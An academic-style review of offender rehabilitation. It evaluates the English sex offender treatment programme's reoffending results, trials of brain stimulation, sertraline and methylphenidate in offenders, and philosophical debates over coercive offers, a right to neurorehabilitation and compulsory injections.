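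The course was officially voluntary. The prison service required each man's consent and did not intend the course for men who flatly denied their offences. But staff knew that a lack of treatment could hold up a man's progress. When they decided whom to treat first, they considered whether this was happening and whether he was past his tariff. Only about one men's prison in six ran the course, so a willing man might have to wait for a transfer.

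*The various faces of vulnerability* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2023) explains that, under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state that detains people mainly because they are dangerous must give them real opportunities to rehabilitate themselves, such as suitable therapy. Without such opportunities, the detention may be arbitrary and therefore unlawful.

### The 2017 evaluation

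Mews and colleagues, who worked for the Ministry of Justice, tested whether the course reduced reoffending. They compared 2,562 men who had started it with 13,219 men convicted of sexual offences who had not, all released between 2002 and 2012. Because the men had not been randomly assigned, the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each man was to enter treatment from 87 factors in his records, including criminal history, and then compared treated men with untreated men who were about equally likely to enter it. Men who dropped out still counted as treated, so the course would not look better merely because the least cooperative men had left.

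The researchers followed the men for an average of 8.2 years after release. Among those who had taken the course, 10.0% committed at least one further sexual offence that the police recorded as proven, compared with 8.0% of the matched men. For offences involving indecent images of children, the figures were 4.4% and 2.9%. The groups were similar on most other measures. If the course caused the whole difference in sexual reoffending, about 50 of the 2,562 men who took it reoffended because of it.

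The gap took a long time to appear. It was only 0.2 percentage points after two years, and 2.1 points among men whom the researchers could follow for seven years. An earlier evaluation of the course covered only two years and found almost identical rates of sexual reconviction, 2.6% for treated men and 2.8% for the others. Treated men had fewer reconvictions for sexual and violent offences combined, which probably made the course look like a modest success.

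The course may not have done harm, despite the headlines. The records contained little about how strongly a man was attracted to children or to violence, and nothing reliable about his motivation. Staff may have steered the more worrying men towards treatment, and those men would have reoffended more often anyway. Mews and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to make the increase in reoffending statistically insignificant, and the differences required are not large. If a third of the treated men had some unrecorded sexual deviancy, it would be enough for 20.3% of such men to enter the course, compared with 14.7% of others, and for 9.6% of them to reoffend, compared with 6.7%.

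It would take much more to hide a real benefit. The results would be compatible with a true reduction of two percentage points only if the deviant men were nearly twice as likely as the others to enter the course and about twice as likely to reoffend, after the researchers had allowed for the 87 factors. So the evaluation is fairly strong evidence that the course did not achieve its purpose, and weaker evidence that it made men worse.

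In another check, limited to the minority of cases where staff had made a full risk assessment around the time of conviction, treated men reoffended slightly less than their matches. The researchers suggest that these men may have been supervised more closely. Many of the untreated men may have taken other cognitive-behavioural courses, so the study did not compare therapy with nothing. The Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2017) cautioned against concluding that a whole group of people had become more dangerous, given that about nine in ten did not reoffend sexually.

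The prison service withdrew the course in 2017 and replaced it with two others, Horizon and Kaizen. Mews and colleagues suggested how the original course might have done harm. In a group where everyone describes a sexual offence, a man may come to feel that his own was not so unusual. At worst, the members may exchange contacts. If either happened, the harm came about in an ordinary way, by listening to other people and drawing conclusions from what they said. An indirect treatment can therefore still be unsafe, and therapists can teach the wrong lesson for most of a decade without anyone noticing.

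The results also weaken Kennedy's case for Kansas. He quoted a government guide that put reoffending at around 15% for treated sexual offenders and as high as 80% for untreated ones, and added that the difference would be significant even if both figures were exaggerated. The English figure for untreated men was 8% over eight years, far below 80%, although it does not directly refute the guide because it counts only proven offences and comes from another country. A state that expects therapy to prevent most sexual reoffending can justify a good deal of pressure, but the English results do not support that expectation.

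### Whether an offer can coerce

Philosophers have mostly discussed pressure of this kind in connection with the castration of sexual offenders, which McMillan (2013) calls highly controversial in *The kindest cut?*. In one of his cases, which Shaw (2014) describes and which is close to the English one, the state will hold a prisoner for as long as he is dangerous, and both sides know that he may get out sooner if he agrees to castration. According to Pugh and Douglas, McMillan thinks such an offer can be coercive if the state intends the man to accept because he dreads staying in prison. Wertheimer and Miller (2014) disagree in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers*. A surgeon who offers a dying patient an operation leaves her no real choice, but she can still validly consent because the surgeon is not proposing to violate her rights if she refuses. On their view, a state that may rightfully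 keep a man in prison does not coerce him by offering an alternative.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that an offer is coercive when it leaves a person to choose between evils, one far worse than the other. Consent to such an offer is usually still valid, in his view, if whoever makes it had no part in creating the predicament. This condition covers the surgeon, who did not cause the patient's disease, but not the state, which locked up the prisoner. Pugh and Douglas suggest that the condition could be relaxed, so that consent is still valid as long as the state did no wrong in locking him up. In his reply, *Surgical castration, coercive offers and coercive effects* (2014), McMillan denies that the argument is about consent and maintains that people can give voluntary, informed consent to an offer and still be wronged by it.

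Each of these theories depends on what happens to the prisoner if he refuses, who put him in that position and what the state intends, not on whether the treatment is a drug. Those facts can be the same for an injection and for 180 hours of group therapy. On Feinberg's measure, pressure grows with the gap between accepting and refusing, so, oddly, a painless course in return for freedom puts more pressure on a man than a drug with unpleasant side effects. Feinberg could reply that a painless course is hardly an evil, so the man is not choosing between two evils. But men on the English course were asked to describe their worst acts to seven other prisoners, which many would regard as a burden.

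Wertheimer and Miller's view distinguishes between some English prisoners, though again not between drugs and therapy. They assume that the state owes the prisoner nothing more than it is already giving him, but officials may owe therapy to a man who is past his tariff and has waited three years for a place on a course. If they tell him that he could progress faster by taking medication, they are taking advantage of their own failure to provide that therapy. On Wertheimer and Miller's account, a proposal can be a threat if it includes failing to meet an obligation, so this one could be coercive. It would be equally coercive if the queue were for medication and officials offered him a course.

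### Prisoners as vulnerable people

Some lawyers doubt that prisoners can consent freely even when nobody intends to coerce them. Ligthart and colleagues describe two sources of vulnerability. One is detention itself, because prisoners depend on the authorities for almost everything. The other is mental illness, brain injury and similar problems. These are far more common in prison than outside, and imprisonment may make them worse.

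The European Court of Human Rights takes the first of these seriously. In a Hungarian case, police officers had a driver catheterised to test for alcohol and drugs, and the judges doubted that a man under the complete control of the police had any choice but to submit. In a Turkish case, they held that a woman in detention could not be expected to keep resisting a gynaecological examination. Some scholars have concluded that courts should presume that prisoners cannot voluntarily consent to medical procedures initiated by prison authorities. The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture has similarly doubted that consent to surgical castration is voluntary when the alternative may be indefinite confinement.

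The committee's objection to castration applies equally to a course. The man's options are still extremely limited, and he may still give in because he sees no other way out. An operation can reasonably require freer consent than a series of conversations, because it does more to a person and may be impossible to undo. But this reason for treating castration more strictly concerns what it does to a man, and would apply even if he were under no more pressure than he would be with a course.

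It would also be hard to protect prisoners by refusing to offer them treatment. Ligthart and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal would be paternalistic, and that treatment might reduce vulnerability caused by illness. Refusal could be disastrous for a man on an indeterminate sentence, because he would have no good way to show that he was safe to release. If the state stopped offering both drugs and courses to pressured prisoners, some of them would stay in prison for longer. The state therefore seems bound to offer treatment even to people whose consent it has good reason to doubt.

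Ligthart and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from the rules for medical research on prisoners. These rules require that the research either benefit participants directly or carry minimal risk, that an ethics board approve it, and that participants can leave at any time. The same safeguards would suit courses. An ethics board might have asked for a long follow-up of the English programme well before 2017. But the right to leave protects a prisoner less if he must explain to the Parole Board why he left.

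### Attending without being persuaded

The best reply to this is that the pressure, though equal, has different effects in the two cases. A man who joins a course to please the Parole Board has agreed only to attend, and he can still reject what the leader says. If the pressure undermines his decision to join, he still has later decisions to make. With a drug, the first decision may be the only one that counts, because a long-acting injection lowers his testosterone for weeks or months even if he regrets it. The same pressure might therefore be acceptable for the course but not for the injection.

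This difference is real, and it applies well to a course like Thinking for a Change when the prison rewards attendance. The man who hit someone in the dinner queue can collect his good-behaviour credits and leave with his beliefs unchanged. The difference applies less well to daily tablets, because a man who changes his mind can stop taking them if the prison doesn't penalise him for it.

The argument that an offender can attend a programme and remain unpersuaded is weakest where the authorities look for signs of inner change before they reward anyone. In Kansas, Lile had to sign an admission of guilt at the start, so he could not attend while openly maintaining his innocence. Kennedy thought this requirement was essential, writing that if the programme admitted a man who still insisted on his innocence, the others would have little incentive to confess. In England, attendance was useful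 to a man mainly as evidence of reduced risk. Completing all 180 hours would probably not have helped him if he then told the Parole Board that he had learned nothing.

A man in either programme could still pretend. Mews and colleagues mention that manipulative men may have joined because they knew it might help them get out. A polygraph may deter him from lying about what he did, but it is a poor way to find out whether he now thinks it was wrong. The reply therefore holds to the extent that even these courses leave him to decide what he believes, while a drug that weakens a desire does not give him the same control over that desire.

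But being able to pretend does not make a man free to disagree, because he stays in prison if he admits he is unpersuaded and may go home if he lies convincingly. If release depends only on taking a drug, he can say that the law is unjust, the doctors are incompetent and he is innocent, and still leave on the agreed date. The pressure to take a drug falls on his body and, through it, on his desires, whereas the pressure to complete a course that assesses him falls on what he says about himself. Some men will end up believing what they have had to repeat for months.

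There is a good case for letting prisoners choose, since they may care about different things. Shaw (2022), in *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights*, argues that the state should offer a choice between prison and rehabilitative treatments where the options are similarly humane and effective. One man may want to reform himself by thinking about why he should not act on his desires, and would feel deprived of that chance if a drug weakened them. Another may be glad to be rid of his desires and dread group sessions. Shaw adds that offering a choice does not make bad options acceptable, since letting a prisoner pick between two kinds of torture does not show him respect. Her condition that the treatments be effective is also harder to meet than it looks, because the English prison service ran its main treatment course for about 25 years before it had good evidence of the long-term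 results.

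## Trials of brain stimulation and medication in offenders

Drugs and brain stimulation can also appear to work for years if researchers measure the wrong outcome. Most trials of neurointerventions in offenders have measured aggression with a questionnaire or a computer game, because these give results within days. Convictions take months or years to collect, and a trial needs hundreds of participants to detect a difference in them. But a man who scores lower on a questionnaire may still hit someone, so only convictions or arrests can show whether a treatment reduces reoffending, which is what courts want from it.

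### A weak current through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, usually for 15 or 20 minutes, causing tingling or itching. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire, but it makes those under the positive electrode more likely to fire. Researchers mostly aim it at the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that helps people plan, control impulses and manage their emotions. Kuhn, Choy and colleagues (2024), in *Prefrontal tDCS modulates risk-taking in male violent offenders*, describe studies that found too little activity there in violent offenders. Researchers hope that increasing this activity would give these offenders more self-control.

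In theory, stimulating the part of the prefrontal cortex that seems to weigh the costs and rewards of retaliating could also make a person more aggressive. Denson, Choy and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* that this could happen if revenge looks rewarding enough.

Sergiou and colleagues (2022), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation targeting the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces reactive aggression*, tested this stimulation on 50 male forensic patients in the Netherlands, all dependent on alcohol or drugs. The men had two 20-minute sessions a day for five days, of either real or sham stimulation, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. They then played a game in which a player earns points and can take points from an opponent who provokes him. Those who had real stimulation retaliated less and also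 reported less reactive aggression (angry responses to provocation).

The treatment may not have worked in the way the researchers expected. Sergiou, Woods and colleagues (2020) reasoned in their trial plan, *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) as an intervention to improve empathic abilities*, that empathy restrains violence and that stimulation might strengthen empathy. The patients' general level of empathy did not change, although one electrical response in their brains grew stronger. The researchers' university, Erasmus University Rotterdam, nevertheless announced more empathy and less criminal behaviour in a news item, *Criminals less aggressive and violent after brain stimulation*. The trial's reported results contain no figures on crime.

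In *Bilateral prefrontal cortex anodal tDCS effects on self-reported aggressiveness* (2018), Molero-Chamizo, Martín Riquel and colleagues gave 41 violent offenders in two Spanish prisons one session of real or sham brain stimulation a day for three days. The sham current came on just long enough to make the skin tingle. The men filled in an aggression questionnaire before the first session and right after the last. Scores for anger and for physical and verbal aggression fell more with the real current than with the sham. But the men were rating how well statements described them in general, and three days gave them little chance to find out whether they had changed. They may simply have felt calmer when they filled in the second questionnaire. The groups were also small, with only seven or eight murderers in each.

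Kuhn and colleagues gave 22 violent offenders and 24 men with no criminal record one real and one sham session, then asked them to inflate virtual balloons for money. Each puff earned more money but could burst the balloon and lose all of it. The researchers concluded that the current improved decisions among the offenders only, though for the number of puffs the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The offenders also inflated their balloons less than the other men did, although the researchers had expected them to be reckless. Better performance in this game is therefore not the same as the restraint that prevents violence.

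Hofhansel, Regenbogen and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulating the criminal brain*, scanned offenders before and after stimulation to see whether it helped them regulate their emotions, and reported that it affected offenders and other people differently. The philosopher Tesink (2025), in *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders*, cites this study and the Dutch trial as reports that tDCS has reduced aggression in forensic settings. That fairly describes how the Dutch patients behaved in the game they played, but a reader could easily take it to mean fewer assaults on the ward or after release, which neither study showed.

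Denson and colleagues pooled 25 experiments that compared real with sham stimulation, including the Dutch and Spanish trials. Most of the participants were students or other healthy volunteers. The average effect on anger and aggression was −0.03 on a scale where −0.2 is a small reduction and −0.5 a medium one, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.24. The current might therefore reduce aggression a little, increase it a little or do nothing. An experiment needs about 64 people in each group to detect a medium effect reliably, and none of the 25 had that many.

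An earlier review, *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, looks much more encouraging. Of the 13 tDCS studies it covers, nine found a significant reduction in aggression and two found a significant increase. But counting studies ignores the size and uncertainty of each result, so it gives too much weight to chance findings from small experiments.

Nobody yet has good evidence that tDCS prevents crime, but it may still help some people. Lasogga, Hofhansel and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting aggression with prefrontal high-definition transcranial direct current stimulation*, tested 41 healthy men and found no overall drop in aggression, but provocation had less influence on the men who received the real current. A German project described in TRR379's *Neurobehavioral effects of repetitive prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* will give repeated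 sessions to violent offenders, among others.

### Sertraline for impulsive violence

The evidence on sertraline is much stronger, because researchers followed hundreds of men through court records. Sertraline, a common antidepressant, makes more serotonin available in the brain. Earlier studies had linked signs of low serotonin activity to impulsiveness and aggression, so raising it might make impulsive men less likely to lash out. In a small pilot study where everyone knew they were taking the drug, men with violent histories became less impulsive, irritable and angry over three months.

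Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, then ran the first large placebo-controlled trial. They recruited men living in the community in New South Wales, Australia, who had at least two convictions for violence and scored high on an impulsiveness questionnaire. Everyone took sertraline for four weeks, so that those who reacted badly or lost interest could drop out early. The researchers then randomly assigned 319 men to continue sertraline for a year and 311 to switch to identical dummy tablets. The main outcome was a conviction for a violent offence committed in the next 12 months. The researchers took this from official records, so it covered even the men who stopped turning up.

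| Outcome | Sertraline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in impulsiveness score by week 22 | 17.7 points | 18.9 points |
| Fall in anger, irritability and assault score by week 22 | 25.1 points | 25.4 points |
| Violent offence within 12 months | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| Violent offence within 24 months | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| Domestic violence offence within 12 months | 19.1% | 24.8% |
| Domestic violence offence within 24 months | 28.2% | 35.7% |

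The questionnaire scores may help explain why the pilot looked so promising. A typical man began the trial with an anger, irritability and assault score of about 72, so without a placebo group, a fall of 25 points would look like a great success. Researchers had chosen these men partly for their high impulsiveness scores, and people chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to average next time. Some may also have wanted to please the nurses. Fewer than half of the men answered these questionnaires at week 22, probably those who were coping best.

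The figures on domestic violence are harder to interpret. The difference at 12 months could easily be due to chance. The difference at 24 months just reached statistical significance, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and had looked at several outcomes. About half of the domestic violence offences also counted as violent offences, so it is odd that violent offending overall did not fall. Perhaps the drug mainly reduced the other offences, such as breaches of protective orders and damage to property. Butler and colleagues suggest that domestic violence may involve stronger emotional reactions, which sertraline might dampen. That is worth testing in a new trial but isn't yet a reason to prescribe the drug.

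Many men also stopped taking their tablets. By week ten, 58% took them on at least five days a week, and by the end of the year only about a quarter did. The trial is therefore a fair test of offering sertraline to impulsive men, but a weaker test of the drug's effect on those who take it. Even among the men who took their tablets most regularly, the researchers found no significant effect on violent offending. The confidence interval for the main result runs from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of a third, so a useful benefit remains possible.

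Butler and colleagues also suggest that the drug added little because both groups already received so much support. Staff phoned every man weekly, saw him monthly and ran a 24-hour helpline. They also referred men to other services and sometimes went to court with them. This support may have narrowed the difference between the groups, but more than a fifth of the men in each group still committed a violent offence within a year, so there was still a lot of violence that the drug could have prevented.

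The support itself may have reduced violent offending. Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation*, compared the placebo group with men who began the four-week introduction but never reached the main trial. In the first year, the placebo group committed 31 violent offences for every 100 years the men spent at liberty, compared with 55 in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for criminal history, mental health and other recorded differences, the placebo group's rate was still over a third lower. But most of the men in the comparison group had lost contact, lost interest or got into new legal trouble, so the placebo group was probably more stable to begin with.

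### Methylphenidate for prisoners with ADHD

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) makes it hard to concentrate, sit still and think before acting. Asherson, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Randomised controlled trial of the short-term effects of OROS-methylphenidate on ADHD symptoms*, estimate that 20–30% of young adult prisoners have it. Methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, is a stimulant that increases the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline in the brain and helps many people with ADHD to concentrate. If it did the same for prisoners, they might behave less disruptively and get more out of education.

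Early results were encouraging. A large Swedish study of national records found that people with ADHD committed fewer crimes during periods when they were taking medication, although their lives may also have been going better in other ways at those times. In a British pilot trial with no placebo group, prisoners' ADHD symptoms improved greatly on medication. Staff also reported them less often for bad behaviour, but there were too few reports to draw any conclusion. According to *The need for speed?*, a review of ADHD medication in prisons, the pilot's researchers attributed only about 20% of the improvement in symptoms to the drug.

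In the main trial, CIAO-II, Asherson, Johansson and colleagues (2023), in *Randomised controlled trial of the short-term effects of osmotic-release oral system methylphenidate*, randomly assigned 200 male prisoners aged 16 to 25 to slow-release methylphenidate or a placebo for eight weeks. ADHD symptoms improved about equally in both groups, as rated by investigators who did not know which treatment each man was taking. Just under half of each group improved by at least a fifth. Other outcomes, including staff ratings of the men's behaviour, did not differ significantly between the groups.

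Eight weeks in custody is too short to study reoffending. But if methylphenidate is supposed to reduce crime by relieving ADHD, a trial in which it did not relieve ADHD counts against that idea. The doses may have been too low, or the men may not have taken them reliably. Many young prisoners also have histories of trauma and drug use, which can cause restlessness and poor concentration that a stimulant won't cure. *Protocol of a monocentric, double-blind, randomized, superiority, controlled trial* (Baggio, Billieux and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for another placebo-controlled trial of methylphenidate in detained people.

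### Whether drugs and courses work equally well

The best trials of sertraline and of cognitive-behavioural programmes have produced similar results. The sertraline result converts to an odds ratio of 1.00 (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.46), and Beaudry and colleagues found almost the same odds ratio and interval for the six larger prison trials of cognitive-behavioural programmes.

These results do not establish that the drug and the courses are equally effective. Each interval ranges from a worthwhile benefit to real harm, so one could be beneficial and the other harmful. The trials also differed in their participants and outcomes. The Australian researchers counted violent offences among men in the community who were all receiving support, while the prison trials mostly counted any reoffending after release. Courses also have a longer record, including many weaker studies with better results,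 whereas sertraline has one large trial.

None of the trials described here compared a drug or brain stimulation with a cognitive-behavioural course. To show that two treatments work about equally well, researchers would have to assign offenders at random to one or the other and decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore. Suppose that 40% of men reoffend after a course, and the aim is to show that the figure after a drug is no more than five percentage points higher. If the two treatments are equally effective, the trial would need about 1,500 men in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this.

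For now, then, it is only an assumption that neurointerventions and cognitive-behavioural programmes are equally effective. Philosophers can reasonably make it in a thought experiment to ask whether anything besides the results matters. The parity argument holds only in principle, so it does not need the assumption. A judge choosing between a programme and medication cannot make the same assumption, and on present evidence cannot promise the public much from either.

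### Medication as an aid to therapy

A drug might still be useful if it helped a man benefit from a cognitive-behavioural programme. Van der Schoot and colleagues explain that poor impulse control makes it hard to foresee consequences, choose between alternatives and stop an unwanted thought, all of which such a programme requires. The men who most need the programme may therefore be the least able to benefit from it.

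The man who punched someone in the dinner queue, for instance, may have written an excellent thinking report and know that the laughter might have nothing to do with him, but that knowledge can't help if he throws the punch before he thinks of it. If a drug gave him another second, he could remember what he had practised. Similarly, a man who stops concentrating after ten minutes may learn little from a two-hour session. According to *Long-term functional outcome in adult prison inmates with ADHD receiving OROS-methylphenidate*, better sustained attention is the most consistent benefit of stimulants in cognitive tests of adults with ADHD.

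Kuhn and colleagues had their participants do a memory task during brain stimulation, because stimulation can have more effect when the person is already using the stimulated part of the brain. A treatment that combined stimulation with behavioural training might therefore have an offender practise staying calm while the current is on.

The trials so far do not show that brain stimulation or medication works in offenders. CIAO-II is discouraging because methylphenidate is unlikely to help prisoners follow a course if it does not improve their concentration. In the Australian trial, sertraline had no measurable benefit beyond that of regular professional support. However, that support was not a thinking-skills course, so a drug might still help someone learn from one.

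To find out whether a drug helps offenders use what they learn on a course, researchers could randomly assign them to four groups: the course with the drug, the course with a placebo, the drug alone, or a placebo alone. Suppose reoffending was 40% with the placebo alone, 38% with the drug alone, 36% with the course and placebo, and 26% with the course and drug. The drug would have cut reoffending by two percentage points on its own and by ten alongside the course, which would suggest that it helped offenders use what they were taught. If it cut reoffending by the same amount either way, it would be a second, separate treatment. The distinction could matter morally, since some critics object less to a drug that supports a person's reasoning than to one that works without it.

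### A right to be offered treatment

Most of the debate concerns whether the state may give offenders these treatments. Dore-Horgan (2022), in *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?*, argues that the state may also have a duty to offer them. The paper uses "neurorehabilitation" to mean giving offenders neurocorrectives, usually alongside other help. The right would apply only when a neurointervention is part of the most effective package available and the state can provide it safely and at reasonable cost. Dore-Horgan does not argue that offenders have a duty to accept the offer or that the state may force them to.

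The argument starts with reasons to think that offenders have a right to ordinary rehabilitation. Prison can damage people's ability to make decisions, control themselves and get on with others. Offenders may deserve to lose their liberty for a time, but they don't deserve to come out less able to live within the law than when they went in, so the state should offset the damage. They also have a right to a realistic hope of release and a decent life afterwards. If injustices for which the state is responsible, such as severe childhood poverty, helped lead someone into crime, the state owes that person some redress.

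Dore-Horgan argues that these reasons do not apply only to behavioural programmes. For example, an invented prisoner named Adam attacked someone in a burst of anger. He has willingly tried several behavioural programmes, none has worked, and he expects to lose control again after release. If a drug would help him where the programmes have failed, the state cannot give him a realistic hope of staying out of prison while refusing him the drug. This goes further than the parity argument, on which the state may offer drugs because it may offer courses. Dore-Horgan derives a duty to offer drugs in some cases from the state's duty to offer courses.

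One objection is that offering Adam a drug insults him. The right to hope rests on respect for offenders as rational people who can change, and the offer implies that he cannot change by reasoning. Dore-Horgan replies that people often use non-rational help without ceasing to be rational. A novelist may need coffee to write, but the novel is still the novelist's achievement, and a smoker who uses nicotine patches still deserves credit for quitting. Adam would still have to decide what to do with his calmer temper. Besides, insisting that he can manage alone and letting him lose his chance of a life among other people may be more disrespectful than offering the drug.

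The reply works well for Adam, who wants to control his temper and cannot. It works less well for Larry, another of Dore-Horgan's cases, who is serving life for murder and still feels little for other people after substantial empathy training. Coffee helps the novelist do what they already want to do, whereas a treatment that made Larry care about others might change what he wants. He could still choose the treatment, but the comparison with coffee no longer shows that the change would be his own achievement.

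The trials raise a more practical difficulty for the right, which covers only treatments that belong in the most effective package. At present it gives Adam no claim to sertraline and Larry no claim to electrical stimulation. Dore-Horgan accepts that whether a treatment qualifies is an empirical matter and expects better treatments to come. The right would make more difference to prisoners addicted to heroin or similar drugs. Dore-Horgan notes that there is much evidence for opioid substitution, yet most prisoners in the United States who need it do not receive it.

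Being offered a drug could also leave some offenders worse off. A man who would rather reform by his own efforts may feel obliged to accept it and think less of himself afterwards. Dore-Horgan answers that people have a right to housing support even though accepting it can hurt their pride, and that the state should also help those who want to manage without the drug. But a parole board might hold a prisoner's refusal of a drug against him, a risk that people who refuse housing support don't face.

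## A compulsory injection and the right to bodily integrity

Even if the state owes Adam the offer of a drug, it does not follow that it may inject him if he refuses. Most writers think it may not, and the obvious reason is his right to bodily integrity. The main challenge to this view comes from Douglas's 2014 article, which concerns injecting an offender with a drug to help rehabilitate him. Douglas leaves surgery aside and does not suggest that the state could force it on anyone.

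### The comparison with prison

Most people think the state may lock up a man for three years without his consent if he has committed a serious assault, though it would be grossly wrong to do this to an innocent person. His crime has made him morally liable to imprisonment, meaning that imprisoning him no longer wrongs him as it would have before. Douglas challenges his opponents to explain why the crime should not also make him liable to a safe injection.

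Real prisons expose people to assault and disease, which would make almost any alternative look good. Douglas therefore compares the injection with an imaginary kind of prison, "minimal incarceration". It severely limits where offenders go and whom they see, but they are as safe and healthy as people outside and can still study, consult lawyers and take part in politics. The argument then runs as follows:

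1. Someone who commits a serious enough crime becomes liable to minimal incarceration without consent.
2. People normally have rights to move about freely and to associate with others, so the crime must have weakened those rights.
3. If a crime can weaken those rights, it may also weaken the right to bodily integrity.
4. The most promising reasons for thinking that the bodily right survives such crimes all fail.
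5. So if minimal incarceration is permissible, an injection is not wrong merely because it enters the offender's body without his consent.

The argument can fail at step 4. To reject that step, an opponent has to defend what Douglas calls the robustness claim, that a person must commit a more serious crime to lose protection against an injection than to lose protection against confinement. The claim has some plausibility. No crime makes a person liable to torture or public humiliation, so offenders keep some rights even after losing the right to move about freely. But police officers handcuff and search people without their consent, so people can plainly lose part of their right to bodily integrity. The dispute is about whether protection against an injection is more like protection against torture or protection against handcuffs.

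An opponent could also say that prison serves a more urgent purpose, such as giving offenders the punishment they deserve. Kirchmair (2019), in *Objections to Coercive Neurocorrectives for Criminal Offenders*, surveys criminal law in a range of countries, finds none that punishes people solely to rehabilitate them, and concludes that injections could not simply replace prison. This seems right, but a court could add an injection to a prison sentence. Douglas needs to assume only that preventing crime is important enough to justify confinement. People who think that only desert can justify prison will reject that assumption, and Douglas's argument gives them no reason to accept injections.

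### Testing the claim on cases

Asking people whether they would rather see an offender imprisoned or injected would not help much. Those who favour injections would not share the usual unease about them, and others may feel it only because they are used to prisons. Douglas therefore looks for cases that do not involve crime.

In a hypothetical case, Jill and Jane each carry a new strain of Ebola that could kill many people. The authorities can stop Jill from spreading it only by quarantining her for three months, and Jane only by injecting her with a drug that makes her non-infectious but does not cure her. Both women refuse. If the right to bodily integrity were more robust, it should take a deadlier threat to justify injecting Jane than to justify confining Jill. Douglas's intuition is, if anything, the reverse, but he claims only that it is not clear the threshold should be higher for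 Jane. He adds that many jurisdictions set the same threshold for forcibly treating dangerous psychiatric patients as for detaining them. This example is less persuasive because such treatment is usually also meant to help the patient.

Shaw objected that an epidemic is an emergency and sentencing usually is not. She also pointed out that the authorities have only two options with each woman, whereas a court can choose between prison, an injection and neither. Douglas (2016) replied to Shaw and a second critic in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*. He says that he used the cases only to show that intuition does not clearly favour the robustness claim. If epidemic cases tell us nothing about sentencing, his opponents cannot use them to support that claim.

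Shaw offers two cases in which it seems better to restrict someone's movement than to interfere with their body. In the first, 11-year-old Anne keeps taking serious risks, and her parents could ground her, hit her or do nothing. In the second, Joe lives in a remote cottage and has a condition that makes him black out while driving. The authorities could ban him from driving, forcibly inject him with a drug that keeps him conscious, or do nothing.

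Douglas agrees about Anne and Joe but explains the cases differently. Hitting Anne involves deliberately causing her pain, which an injection need not involve. Banning Joe from driving is much milder than imprisoning him and may not infringe his right to free movement. That right doesn't cover every means of moving about, so the state may stop a poor man from driving a dangerously run-down car, however much he depends on it.

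We can test the answer about Joe by making his ban more like prison. Suppose the authorities could keep him off the road only by locking him up for a year. Many people would then see the injection as the lesser imposition, but they would probably also want Joe to choose for himself. Douglas notes that when two measures would both work, it generally seems better to let the person pick one than to impose either. So even if the two rights are equally robust, a court that could offer a choice between prison and an injection would have a reason not to impose the injection.

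### Harm and disrespect

Perhaps rights against killing and torture are so robust because these acts do such great harm. If so, a compulsory injection should be easier to justify than even minimal incarceration, which breaks up relationships and ends careers, whereas many drugs have only minor side effects. A medically safe act can still do terrible harm through the way the victim experiences it, as a rape that causes no injury does. But Douglas doubts that people experience injections in anything like this way. Very large numbers of children and health workers have vaccinations that they could not easily avoid, and if this were deeply distressing, people would have noticed.

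Vaccination is an imperfect guide, because it protects the person who has it and isn't meant to change what he wants. Shaw cites a closer comparison, a study of psychiatric inpatients who mostly preferred seclusion or physical restraint to forced medication. Douglas gives three reasons for caution: the patients may have objected to the drugs' mental effects rather than the injection; psychiatric drugs were less safe in 1981, when these patients were in hospital; and people already in hospital lose little further freedom when staff seclude them. These doubts are reasonable, but the study is the only direct evidence in the exchange on whether people find forced medication worse than seclusion or restraint, and it does not favour Douglas.

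Torture and killing also attack a person's agency, the ability to decide and act for oneself. They may damage that ability or express the view that the victim lacks it or that it does not matter. Douglas argues that prison can do both. Solitary confinement can cause hallucinations, and a jailer who thinks of prisoners as dangerous animals shows them as much contempt as a doctor who injects them because he thinks of them that way.

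Shaw replies that some acts, such as flogging, express contempt whatever the person doing them thinks. She considers a forced injection of a mind-altering drug worse in one way. Flogging at least gives the offender a reason not to reoffend, whereas the injection implies that his motives are so poor that someone else has to rebuild them.

Douglas thinks flogging is disrespectful mainly because it deliberately causes pain, and that forced vaccination in a pandemic expresses little or no disrespect. He adds that the insult Shaw describes is about the offender's mind, so it doesn't support a right over his body. The insult may also be true of some offenders, and imprisonment implies that offenders are unfit to live among other people, which is arguably as bad.

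These replies are fairly strong against an objection to the needle alone. They are weaker when three officers have to hold down a man who is shouting at them to stop. But officers may also have to carry a man to his cell, so force alone does not distinguish the injection from imprisonment.

### Whether prison is a safe starting point

The other critic, Barn (2016), argues in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?* that the comparison with prison would justify too much. If an injection is acceptable because it harms an offender and threatens his agency no more than prison does, then so is any other intervention that meets the same conditions. Barn invents two examples. In one, a simulation makes an offender suffer his own crime as its victim and makes the punishment seem longer than it is. In the other, a drug makes a released offender sleep from six in the evening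 until six in the morning, which keeps him away from the gangs and drugs he used to encounter at night. He is freer than he would be in prison, yet most people would be reluctant to force this on him.

Douglas denies that he relies on such a general principle. Harm and threats to agency are two possible reasons why one right might be more robust than another, and there may be more. He also thinks both inventions threaten agency more than minimal incarceration does, because the simulation presumably inflicts suffering on purpose and the sleeping drug prevents the man from acting at all. A prisoner can't go out at night either, but in his locked cell he can still read, argue with his cellmate or write to his daughter.

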